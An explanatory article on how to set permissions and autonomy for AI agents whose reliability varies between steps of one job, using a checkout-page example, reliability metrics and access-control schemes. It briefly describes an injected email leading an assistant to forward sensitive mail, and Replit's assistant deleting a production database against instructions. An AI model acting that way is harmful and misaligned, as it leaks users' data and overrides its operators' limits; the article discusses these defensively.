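# Setting permissions for AI agents whose reliability varies within a single task

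## What uneven competence means for an agent's permissions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools over many steps. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until the job is complete or it needs a person. A chatbot, by contrast, stops after answering a question. Companies have begun to give agents whole jobs, which usually come with access to files, databases and email accounts.

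Organisations mostly grant access to an agent as a whole, but an agent may carry out one step of a job almost perfectly and fail at the next. A step, or subtask, is a part of the job that can succeed or fail by itself. It is therefore hard to decide once, for the entire job, how much the agent should be able to access and how far it should act without a check.

### Ability, permission and reliability

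Agents affect the world through tool calls, which are single actions sent to other software, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a database query or an email. In Anthropic's example of an agent that files expenses after a business trip, the model could read a receipt without tools but couldn't submit it. Anthropic counts four components in an agent, and a company that switches to a better model replaces only one of them. The model supplies the competence, and the harness is the set of instructions and guardrails it runs under. The other two components are the tools and the environment, which determines the files, websites and systems the agent can reach.

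An agent's permissions are what it is technically able to reach and change. Its autonomy is how far it may use those permissions without someone checking first. The two are easy to confuse, but an example from the security organisation OWASP shows the difference. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in OWASP's list of the main risks in applications built on language models, describes an assistant with access to a user's mailbox, which it needs to summarise incoming mail. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the mailbox for sensitive information and forwards it. OWASP offers three remedies: install a mail tool that cannot send, log the assistant in with read-only rights, or let it draft messages but require the user to press "send". The first two each remove a permission, while the third leaves the permission in place and reduces the assistant's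 autonomy.

An agent can have a lot of capability and little autonomy, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes one agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs unsupervised in the background all day, and another that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback. The essay's main claim is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses the word differently, defining an agent's autonomy level as the most complex class of task at which its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. This definition measures competence and doesn't specify who checks the work.

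What an agent can do, what its owner allows it to do, and how often it does it correctly are three separate questions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an agent may be capable of an action and have legitimate access to everything the action requires, even when the evidence no longer justifies letting it act. Shajari's example is a trading agent whose owner tested it under certain assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption can invalidate those assumptions, so that the tests no longer justify letting the agent trade alone, even though the agent, its tools and its credentials have not changed.

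Reliability is the probability that the agent does a given kind of step correctly. A single success shows that the agent can do the step but tells an owner little about how often it will. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares two statistics that researchers use to express this difference: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. For p = 0.9 and ten attempts, pass@k is practically 1 and pass^k is about 0.35. An agent can therefore look finished when measured by pass@k even though its pass^k suggests it is unfit for unattended daily use.

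### Where the idea of jagged competence comes from

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" (Metz, 2026, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*). In a post of July 25, 2024, he used it to describe how leading language models could solve complex mathematical problems but fail to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, replied three minutes later with a link to a 2023 paper about a "jagged frontier", and Karpathy conceded that he might have seen it before. O'Toole (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concludes that the paper probably inspired the term.

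*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, reports a field experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group were given either no AI or the April 2023 version of GPT-4. On a set of product-development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work and did it 25.1% faster. But on a business case designed to be beyond the model's abilities, 84.5% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. The model handled the spreadsheet correctly but missed a clue in the interview notes, and consultants tended to follow its analysis to the wrong conclusion, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

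GPT-4 is obsolete and the percentages are out of date, but it remains true that a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that seems similarly difficult, "even within the same knowledge workflow". Jagged competence is high reliability on some steps and low reliability on others that look similar or belong to the same job. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes it as low average error alongside failures on particular inputs. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described leading systems as jagged, and more recent measurements of agents at work also find large differences between steps.

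People's abilities are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jaggedness against a human baseline. A model whose strengths and weaknesses follow the usual human pattern counts as smooth, however good or bad it is overall. A manager who gives an engineer access to a live database because the engineer writes good code is relying on a correlation between skills that usually holds in people. That correlation is a much weaker basis for giving an agent the same access.

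### A job with five steps

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic's customers made through its API in early 2026, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so a software job is a fair example. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to speed up its checkout page. The agent reads logs, writes a patch, runs tests, changes the production database, and notifies customers.

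| Step | What the agent does | Access it needs | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Searches the shop's records of past requests and traces the delay to one database query | Read access to the logs | Point the rest of the work at the wrong cause |
| Write a patch | Rewrites the code that issues the query | Write access to a working copy of the code | Leave a fault that tests or a colleague can still find |
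| Run tests | Runs automatic checks on the patch, using a test database | The right to run programs in a test environment | Let a faulty patch through |
| Change the production database | Adds an index, a lookup structure that speeds up searches, to the live database of orders | Write access to the live database | Block purchases or destroy order records |
| Send customers a notice | Emails customers that checkout will be briefly unavailable | Customers' addresses and the mailing system | Put a false or confusing message in thousands of inboxes |

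No single level of trust in the agent suits this whole job, partly because its competence varies between steps. Adding the index takes a one- or two-line database command, and the agent may already have run the same command in testing, on a table of a few hundred rows, where it finished at once. On a live table with millions of orders, the plain form of that command makes some database systems block new orders until it finishes. Doing the test step well is therefore weak evidence that the agent will do the production step well, even though the command is the same.

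The consequences differ as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists properties of a task that should govern how a person or an agent delegates it, including criticality (how bad a failure would be), verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility. It treats drafting an email as reversible, but not sending one outside the organisation or deleting a database. The patch scores well on all of these properties because the company can read it, test it and revert it. The company can easily check the notice before sending it but cannot recall it afterwards. The database change is between the two because the company can drop an index again but cannot recover the sales it lost while customers could not pay.

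An average over the whole job would hide most of this. Reading logs and running tests might take hundreds of tool calls, while sending the notice takes one, so a success rate per call would mostly measure the reading and testing. Anthropic estimated from a sample of nearly a million tool calls that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, giving an email to a customer as an example. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions from the limited context around each call. But if irreversible actions are anywhere near that rare, an agent could get every one wrong and still have an excellent overall success rate.

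Weighted scores do not necessarily help. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites an example from a software vendor's documentation in which the system quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risk probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's password scores only 0.38 if the other two risks are absent, so the system lets it through. Zabolotnii instead proposes a set of mandatory conditions, each of which can block the action regardless of the others. With yes-or-no risk signals, a weighted score gives the same results as these conditions only if its threshold is so low that any one signal is enough to block, in which case the weights make no difference. For the checkout job, an excellent record with patches should therefore not give the agent permission to email customers.

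If a company sets one level of trust for the whole job, a level strict enough for the database change makes the agent wait for a person before it opens a log file, while one loose enough for reading logs may let it write to every customer unchecked. Some organisations already vary the agent's authority during the work. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one respondent described wide use of AI for coding and code review, with models reviewing other models' code, while architecture, the overall design of a system, was left to people. Another organisation used autonomous agents to modernise old systems but kept high-stakes architectural decisions under human control. These boundaries follow stages of software development, which are coarser than steps, and the interviews describe current practice without testing whether the boundaries are in the right places.

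### Why a better agent does not remove the problem

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect less from waiting or paying for a better model than headline scores suggest. A model's competence can be pictured as a bridge, where the pylons are tasks it has mastered and the planks between them are its guesses, which sag more over longer gaps. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone who walks across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users therefore meet a model's weak regions more often than a count of those regions would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole walk safer, but 80% of it is still on the longer spans.

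That last result depends on progress adding pylons evenly. A developer who trains a model on its known weak points would add pylons in the long gaps, making the spans more equal. The figures that Morris and colleagues use to illustrate their index include a small example of something like this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, both above the average. The index, which measures the spread between such scores, fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Two benchmarks cannot establish a trend, and the researchers expect jaggedness to last, although they allow that it may be a passing phase.

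Even if unevenness shrinks, the company with the slow checkout page still has to decide what its agent may do at each step. Models differ in their strengths and gaps, so what the company has learned about where its old agent fails may not apply to the replacement. Reliability may also improve later than ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that reliability gains lagged behind accuracy gains among reasoning models, and that larger models were often less consistent from one run to the next. Even if an agent were equally reliable at all five steps, the company would still want a check on emails, though perhaps not on patches, because a mistaken email is harder to withdraw than a faulty patch. A single level of trust would be safe for the whole job only if the agent almost never made mistakes.

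### Six ways to set permissions

Companies and researchers have developed or proposed several schemes for deciding what an agent may do, and an organisation can combine them.

- Role-based access attaches a fixed set of permissions to a job role, such as "software engineer", and gives that set to whoever, or whatever, fills the role.
- Task-scoped access works out the permissions for one assigned task and withdraws them afterwards, which *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) considers feasible for agents because their tasks arrive as text that software can process.
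- Per-action approval requires a person to accept each consequential tool call before it runs.
- An automated reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person; in the coding agent Codex, as Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes, the Auto-review feature gives a separate reviewer agent the final say only on actions at the boundary of what the agent may do unapproved.
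- Capability-conditioned permission makes access, or the degree of autonomy, depend on the agent's measured reliability at that kind of step.
- Escalation on the agent's own confidence lets the agent proceed when it estimates that it will probably succeed, and has it hand the step to a person when it does not.

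## How reliability varies between the steps of one job

Setting permissions for each step takes more effort than setting them once for the whole job. The effort is worthwhile only if the agent's reliability differs widely between steps and the owner can find out where it is low.

### Success by kind of work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. A classifier, itself an AI agent, judged whether the coding agent had succeeded, and OpenAI graded difficulty by the time a person would probably need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably tilts the results towards work that someone can check, such as code that either runs or crashes.

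On November 18, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a sequel with the same main title as the original. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the sequel's estimates for different kinds of work between August 1 and October 18. Agents succeeded without human intervention in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, compared with 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

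Task length made much less difference. In October, agents finished 46% of tasks of two to four human hours unaided, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling the length therefore lowered the completion rate by 11 percentage points, while the gap between monitoring and inference tasks was 54 points. The two kinds of task may also differ in typical length, which would explain some of that gap. But if each doubling lowers the rate by about 11 points, inference tasks would have to be roughly thirty times as long as monitoring tasks for length to explain all of it.

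Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, overstated how often agents fail complex inference coding tasks. The 75% failure rate includes any task that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. Interventions are common; over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the September post involved at least one. An agent that succeeds after one correction needs a checkpoint, whereas there is no reason to give access to an agent that cannot do the work at all. The 79% success rate on training-run checks may also mislead. If most runs are healthy, an agent can be right most of the time by reporting that nothing is wrong, and a single success rate does not separate those reports from the faults it caught.

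The trend over time is even harder to interpret. In March, agents finished only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. OpenAI compared the two months with an updated method and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement.

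A made-up example shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose an agent succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, it would succeed 52% of the time overall. If they learned from its failures and gave it four monitoring tasks for every inference task, the same agent would succeed 68% of the time. A company that widened the agent's permissions because of the higher average might then give it the inference tasks that its staff had learned not to give it.

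Other developers report how much people still take part in the work rather than how often the agent succeeds. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Anthropic estimates, partly from Claude's own ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. People may join in because the agent failed, because company rules require it or out of habit, so an owner can't tell from either figure which steps went wrong.

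### Checkable tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found a similar division between work that someone can check quickly and work that calls for judgment. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

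METR also gave models tasks that require judgment, including scoring philosophical arguments and designing a new evaluation of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Apparently a design can clear that bar without being useful to METR's staff. These ratings are grades, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's percentages.

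One explanation for the difference is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment in interviews and complained about "AI slop", but also said that the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, a recent OpenAI model.

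The checkout job includes some steps that are easy to verify and others that are hard to verify. A test passes or fails within minutes, and the database's response time shows whether the index helped. Deciding whether customers need a notice, and how alarming it should sound, requires judgment. Feedback on that decision comes late, as complaints or lost orders, if it comes at all. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, so a company may have the poorest measurements for the steps where it has the most reason to doubt the agent.

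The standard time horizon describes tasks on which the model fails half the time, so an owner can't simply let the agent work alone on anything shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses an 80% success threshold instead and compares forecasts from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours from a composite of benchmark scores. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google's (about 9 minutes).

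Some of this gap may come from the tasks. If a fifth of what researchers delegate is impossible or too vaguely described to complete, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison, along with doubts about the composite score. But a company that wants to predict how an agent will perform for its own staff has to count vague requests, because its staff will make them.

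The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, though it rose fairly steadily outside that range. Several steps of the checkout job would take an engineer between 2 and 30 minutes, so their length helps little in predicting which one the agent will get wrong.

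*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human timings on which the horizons depend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the timings as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An owner setting permissions needs to know what a given model can do today, and METR's evidence is therefore much weaker on that than on how fast models are improving.

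### Failing always and failing sometimes

An average success rate of 80% can describe two different agents. One always succeeds at four kinds of step and always fails at the fifth. The other succeeds at every kind of step four times out of five. An owner can give the first agent permission for the four kinds of step it always completes and withhold permission for the fifth. Withholding a permission from the second agent helps much less, because it can fail at any kind of step.

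*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University, defines a measure called outcome consistency. It can distinguish an agent that always succeeds at some kinds of step and always fails at others from an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at every kind. The researchers run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)² from the success rate p, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the agent gets it right half the time. If each kind of step counts as one task, the first agent has a consistency of 1 and the second has (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

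The twelve proposed metrics fall into four groups. The consistency group includes measures of whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order on each run and uses similar amounts of time and money.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% when a tool times out has a robustness of 0.8 to that fault. The other disturbances tested are reworded instructions and changes to the environment that preserve its meaning, such as reordered data fields or different date formats. Moving from a test database to a live one is a larger change than any of these, so an agent that loses accuracy when fields are reordered is a poor candidate for that move.

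Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. One metric, calibration, measures how closely that confidence matches results. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Another metric, discrimination, compares every success with every failure and gives the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks will fail.

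The last group, safety, combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves safety out, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The researchers also advise users to examine the individual metrics that matter for their application. This is sensible because an overall score can hide failures, just as an average over steps can.

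Reliability lagged behind accuracy across the 15 models that the researchers tested on two benchmarks. Overall reliability hardly improved over 24 months of model releases, and the main developers' models were about equally reliable. Consistency and predictability needed the most work. The study dates from February 2026, so it does not cover the newest models, and the gap may have narrowed since. One of the researchers' examples of unreliability outside the laboratory is close to the checkout job. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

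If an agent gets a step right 60% of the time, then in five independent attempts it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@k) and an 8% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^k). Which number an owner should look at depends on the step. The agent can write five patches and keep one that passes the tests, as long as the tests can tell a good patch from a bad one. It can't do the same with notices to customers, because they receive every notice it sends. Low reliability is tolerable where errors are noticed and do no damage, but a step that acts on the outside world has to go right every time.

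The 99% also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose 60% of patches are of a type the agent always gets right, and the rest are of a type it always gets wrong. The chance of at least one success then stays at 60% however many attempts the owner allows. High outcome consistency is a sign that retries will not help, though it also makes the agent's weak spots easier to map.

### From five steps to one job

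Suppose, using invented numbers, that the checkout agent is 99% reliable on each of four steps and 60% reliable on the change to the production database. Its average reliability over the five steps is (4 × 0.99 + 0.60) / 5, or about 91%. But the job succeeds only if all five steps do, and if errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.99⁴ × 0.60, or about 58%. An owner who knew only the average might expect nine jobs in ten to succeed, when fewer than six would.

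The assumption of independence hardly matters in this case, because when one step is much weaker than the others, its reliability largely determines the job's success rate. The job can succeed at most 60% of the time, the rate of its weakest step. It must succeed at least 56% of the time, because its failure rate cannot exceed the sum of the steps' failure rates, 4 × 1% + 40% = 44%. If the agent were instead equally reliable on all five steps, with the same average of about 91%, assuming independence would give a success rate of 63%, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 56% to 91%.

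Checking the database change would raise the job's success rate the most. If a person checked that step and corrected every error, the rate would rise from 58% to 96%. If the agent instead became perfect at the four strong steps, the rate would rise only to 60%. With the database change checked, checks on all the other steps could add at most four more points, though the owner might still want one on the customer notice.

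Multiplying the reliabilities assumes that no error gets corrected, which is too pessimistic for some steps. If the patch were the 60% step and the tests caught every faulty patch, one independent retry would raise that step's reliability to 84% and the whole job's to about 81%. A retry on the live database helps less, because the failed attempt may already have blocked orders.

An error can also undermine later work that was otherwise sound. The Rundown AI reports that on October 7, 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of the mathematical manuscripts it had released the day before, because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. In the checkout job, an agent that blames the wrong database query may then write a correct patch for that query and pass every test. Scoring each step separately would show one failure and several successes, even though the page's loading problem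 remained.

To do this arithmetic for a real job, a company needs the reliability of each step, but most of the published figures measure something else. OpenAI's 79% and 25% compare different kinds of whole task across the work of many researchers, so multiplying them would not give the success rate of a project that includes both. METR also tests models on separate tasks. Google's 88% is a share of code changes and does not show which parts of a change people contributed. The Princeton metrics come from repeated runs of whole tasks. Some of them compare the sequences of actions within those runs, but they measure whether the agent did the same things each time, and an agent can consistently make the same mistake.

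There are fewer comparisons of steps within one job, and they are less detailed. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet but not the interview notes. Anthropic has described how Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix, an order of work similar to that in the checkout job. Both cases show that steps in one job can call for different treatment, but neither gives reliability figures for each step that an owner could multiply together.

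### What success at a similar step is worth

Without a measurement for each step, a company has to infer an agent's reliability from steps that look similar. Gans illustrates jagged intelligence with a bridge with uneven spans, a simplified version of a mathematical model that shows how wrong such inferences can be. In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer varies along it like a random walk (Brownian motion). The AI knows the answers at scattered points and interpolates between them. For a task in a gap of length X, at a distance d from one end, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. This error is zero at the known points, reaches X/4 in the middle of the gap and averages X/6 across it.

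The known points are scattered at random, so the gaps between them vary in length, and a task chosen at random tends to fall in a long one. If X is the length of a gap, the average length of the gap around such a task is the mean of X² divided by the mean of X, which for randomly scattered points is exactly twice the average gap length. Since the average error is proportional to the length of the gap, a benchmark that gave every gap equal weight would measure half the average error that users encounter.

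Gans defines the benefit of using the AI for a task as 1 − error/q, where q is large if the stakes are low or the answer is easy to check. A user who cannot see where the gaps are should use the AI only if q is at least as large as the average error that users encounter. On the bridge, a walker who tolerates an average span of up to 6 metres should refuse to cross, because the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A walker who can see the pylons can do better by crossing only the 2-metre spans.

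If an agent is granted access to everything a job requires, that includes access for the steps where it is unreliable. Granting access step by step can limit the agent to the steps it handles reliably, and can be worthwhile even when a blanket grant is not. But the user has to find out which steps those are. Gans derives a limit on how fast a user can learn from experience where an AI is reliable, and learning is slow when tasks vary in many ways or reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. This slows any scheme that bases permissions on measured reliability, since each kind of step needs its own trials.

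How much an average misleads depends on assumptions that may not hold. In the model, users' tasks are spread evenly along the line and the AI's knowledge is scattered at random. In practice, developers train AIs on the kinds of work that customers bring, and users such as OpenAI's researchers can choose what to delegate. Both would make the agent's record better than the model predicts. The factor of two is therefore not an estimate for any real agent, but the argument still explains how an agent can have a respectable average and a serious weakness in one area.

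Gans takes the gaps as given. Tsiokos looked for their origin in an experiment published in October 2026, and traced some failures to an intermediate skill that a neural network had only partly learned. Tsiokos trained small networks on a game in which each board has five slots, each with a total. To predict the next board, a network needs the total in the first slot and the position of a hidden switch. A high first-slot total turns the switch on, a low one turns it off, and a middling one leaves it unchanged. Adding up the slots is the intermediate skill, and predicting the next board is the final task.

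On ordinary games the networks were almost perfect, with an average error below 0.0003 bits against a pass mark of 0.01. Tsiokos also constructed sequences in which up to eight middling boards followed the one that set the switch, so a network had to remember the switch's position. On these sequences the worst predictions were off by about 0.25, measured as the distance between the predicted and correct probabilities. The correct probabilities for "on" and "off" are exactly 0.25 apart, so the error was about as large as if the network had mistaken the switch's position.

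Tsiokos then tested what the networks had learned about adding. Using a network's internal state, a simple classifier could recover the first slot's total 97–98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5–10% of the time. The networks had learned the part of the skill that the final task rewarded. Even that part was imprecise, and the boards they misclassified clustered near the cut-offs between low, middling and high, where a small error in the total changes the category.

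A better intermediate skill removed some but not all of these failures. When Tsiokos fed a network's own learned totals directly into its predictions, the number of misread boards fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Even when Tsiokos supplied exact totals, some errors remained. Networks misread at most 2 boards if each possible total had its own input, and between 10 and 317 if the total arrived as a number. Further training could also damage the skill. A single update on the final task made a perfect adding network inexact, unless Tsiokos blocked the training signal from reaching it.

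Unlike the figures from OpenAI and METR, these results compare steps within one task. But they come from networks with a few dozen internal units, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems fail for the same reason. If they do, an agent's record on ordinary jobs would be a poor guide to its weak steps, because the largest errors appeared on sequences Tsiokos built to expose them. A comparable test for the checkout agent would run the index command on a copy of the database with millions of rows while simulated orders arrive. The company would repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.

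## Access set by role and by task

A company has to give its agent some access on the first day, usually before it knows how reliable the agent is at each step. Most companies already have systems that set staff access by job, or sometimes by current task, and these systems don't require measuring how well anyone does the work.

### Roles and least privilege

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, argued that commercial and civilian organisations should not rely on discretionary access control, in which users decide who else may use the files they control. Under role-based access, an administrator defines a role such as "software engineer", attaches permissions to it, and assigns people to it. When someone tries to open a file or change a record, the system checks whether any of their roles permits it. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) explain that users cannot grant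 access themselves, because permissions belong to roles and administrators decide who holds each role.

The main benefit of setting access by role is easier administration. NIST, the US standards agency where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked, points out that users and permissions are numerous and change quickly, while roles stay fairly stable. An organization with 200 employees and 50 permissions would have to make and update 10,000 decisions if it considered each permission separately for each employee. With ten roles, it would have 500 decisions, plus a role assignment for each employee.

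The drawback is that a role has to include everything its holder might ever need. At the online shop, the software engineer role would probably cover the logs, the code, the test environment and the production database, and leave the mailing system to customer support. An agent in that role would get stuck at the last step of the checkout job. It could also change live orders during a step that only required reading logs.

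That conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every user and program should have only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident, error or attack. Organisations knew the principle but still set access by role. Halil Burak Noyan, an independent researcher, argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that changing a person's access for every task took too much time and coordination. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held.

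Agents make it harder to decide on permissions in advance. A phone app has a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when a user installs it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no fixed program, so nobody knows what access it needs until someone gives it a task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, saying that the work is done. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment.

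But as Noyan argues, an agent is in one respect easier to govern than an employee, because its task arrives as text. A classifier can work out a new set of permissions in milliseconds each time someone assigns a task, whereas an employee would have to file a request and wait.

### Working out permissions from the task

Noyan built and tested such a system. The agent receives a permission only if three checks allow it. A role ceiling sets the maximum permissions for agents in each department. A task classifier, a small language model, uses the task description to estimate how likely the task is to need each permission. A short list of forbidden combinations blocks pairs of permissions that are dangerous together. One rule prevents an agent from both reading the database and emailing people outside the company, except in four departments whose work requires both.

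The experiment used 600 task descriptions from a fictional company with six departments. Each description was labeled with the minimum set of permissions the task required, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 descriptions and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for 1, 2 or 3 points, with riskier permissions scoring higher, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points. The classifier needed higher confidence to grant a risky permission than a harmless one.

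| Checks in use | Exposure removed, weighted by severity | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounted for nearly all of the reduction in exposure. Adding the role ceiling removed another 0.2% of the exposure, all of it from two tasks that needed the permission they lost. The measure counts every permission removed, whether or not the task needed it, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100%.

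The classifier left in place permissions worth 4.89 points per task on average, of which only 0.53 points were unnecessary. Removing those unnecessary permissions would raise the score from 84% to at most 86%. Most of the reduction occurs because a typical task needs only two or three of the 15 permissions.

Disruption to ordinary work is a bigger problem. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that its precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks needed) should average at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan tried as an alternative classifier, came closer to meeting the first, withholding a needed permission in 11% of tasks. But it granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the trained classifier at the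 same thresholds.

An agent that lacks a permission it needs either fails the task or has to ask a person for more access. If a company gave its agents 100 tasks a day, about 20 would lead to a failure or a request. Staff who approved every request without reading it would undo much of the benefit of limiting access.

The classifier never granted a forbidden pair of permissions, so the rules against those pairs had no effect when it was in use. Noyan therefore also tested the rules on the role ceilings alone, as if an attacker had bypassed the classifier. The rules cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in a pair, but a department's ceiling usually includes both. Noyan suggests enforcing the rules while the agent works, so that using one permission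 blocks the other, but has not tested this.

These results come from invented tasks, all legitimate, in the same six departments the classifier was trained on. Noyan did not test descriptions written to trick the classifier, and an attacker might gain extra permissions by altering a task description. The figures are better evidence that roles are far too broad than of how well a classifier would perform in a real company.

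### When the agent does not yet know what it needs

Setting permissions from the task description works only if the description reveals what the task involves. "Speed up the checkout page" mentions neither a database nor customers, and the agent discovers that it needs a database index only after reading the logs. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists this among the basic difficulties. An agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives authority, because the agent chooses its tools and resources as it learns more. The survey suggests authorising limited exploration first and treating any further access as a separate request.

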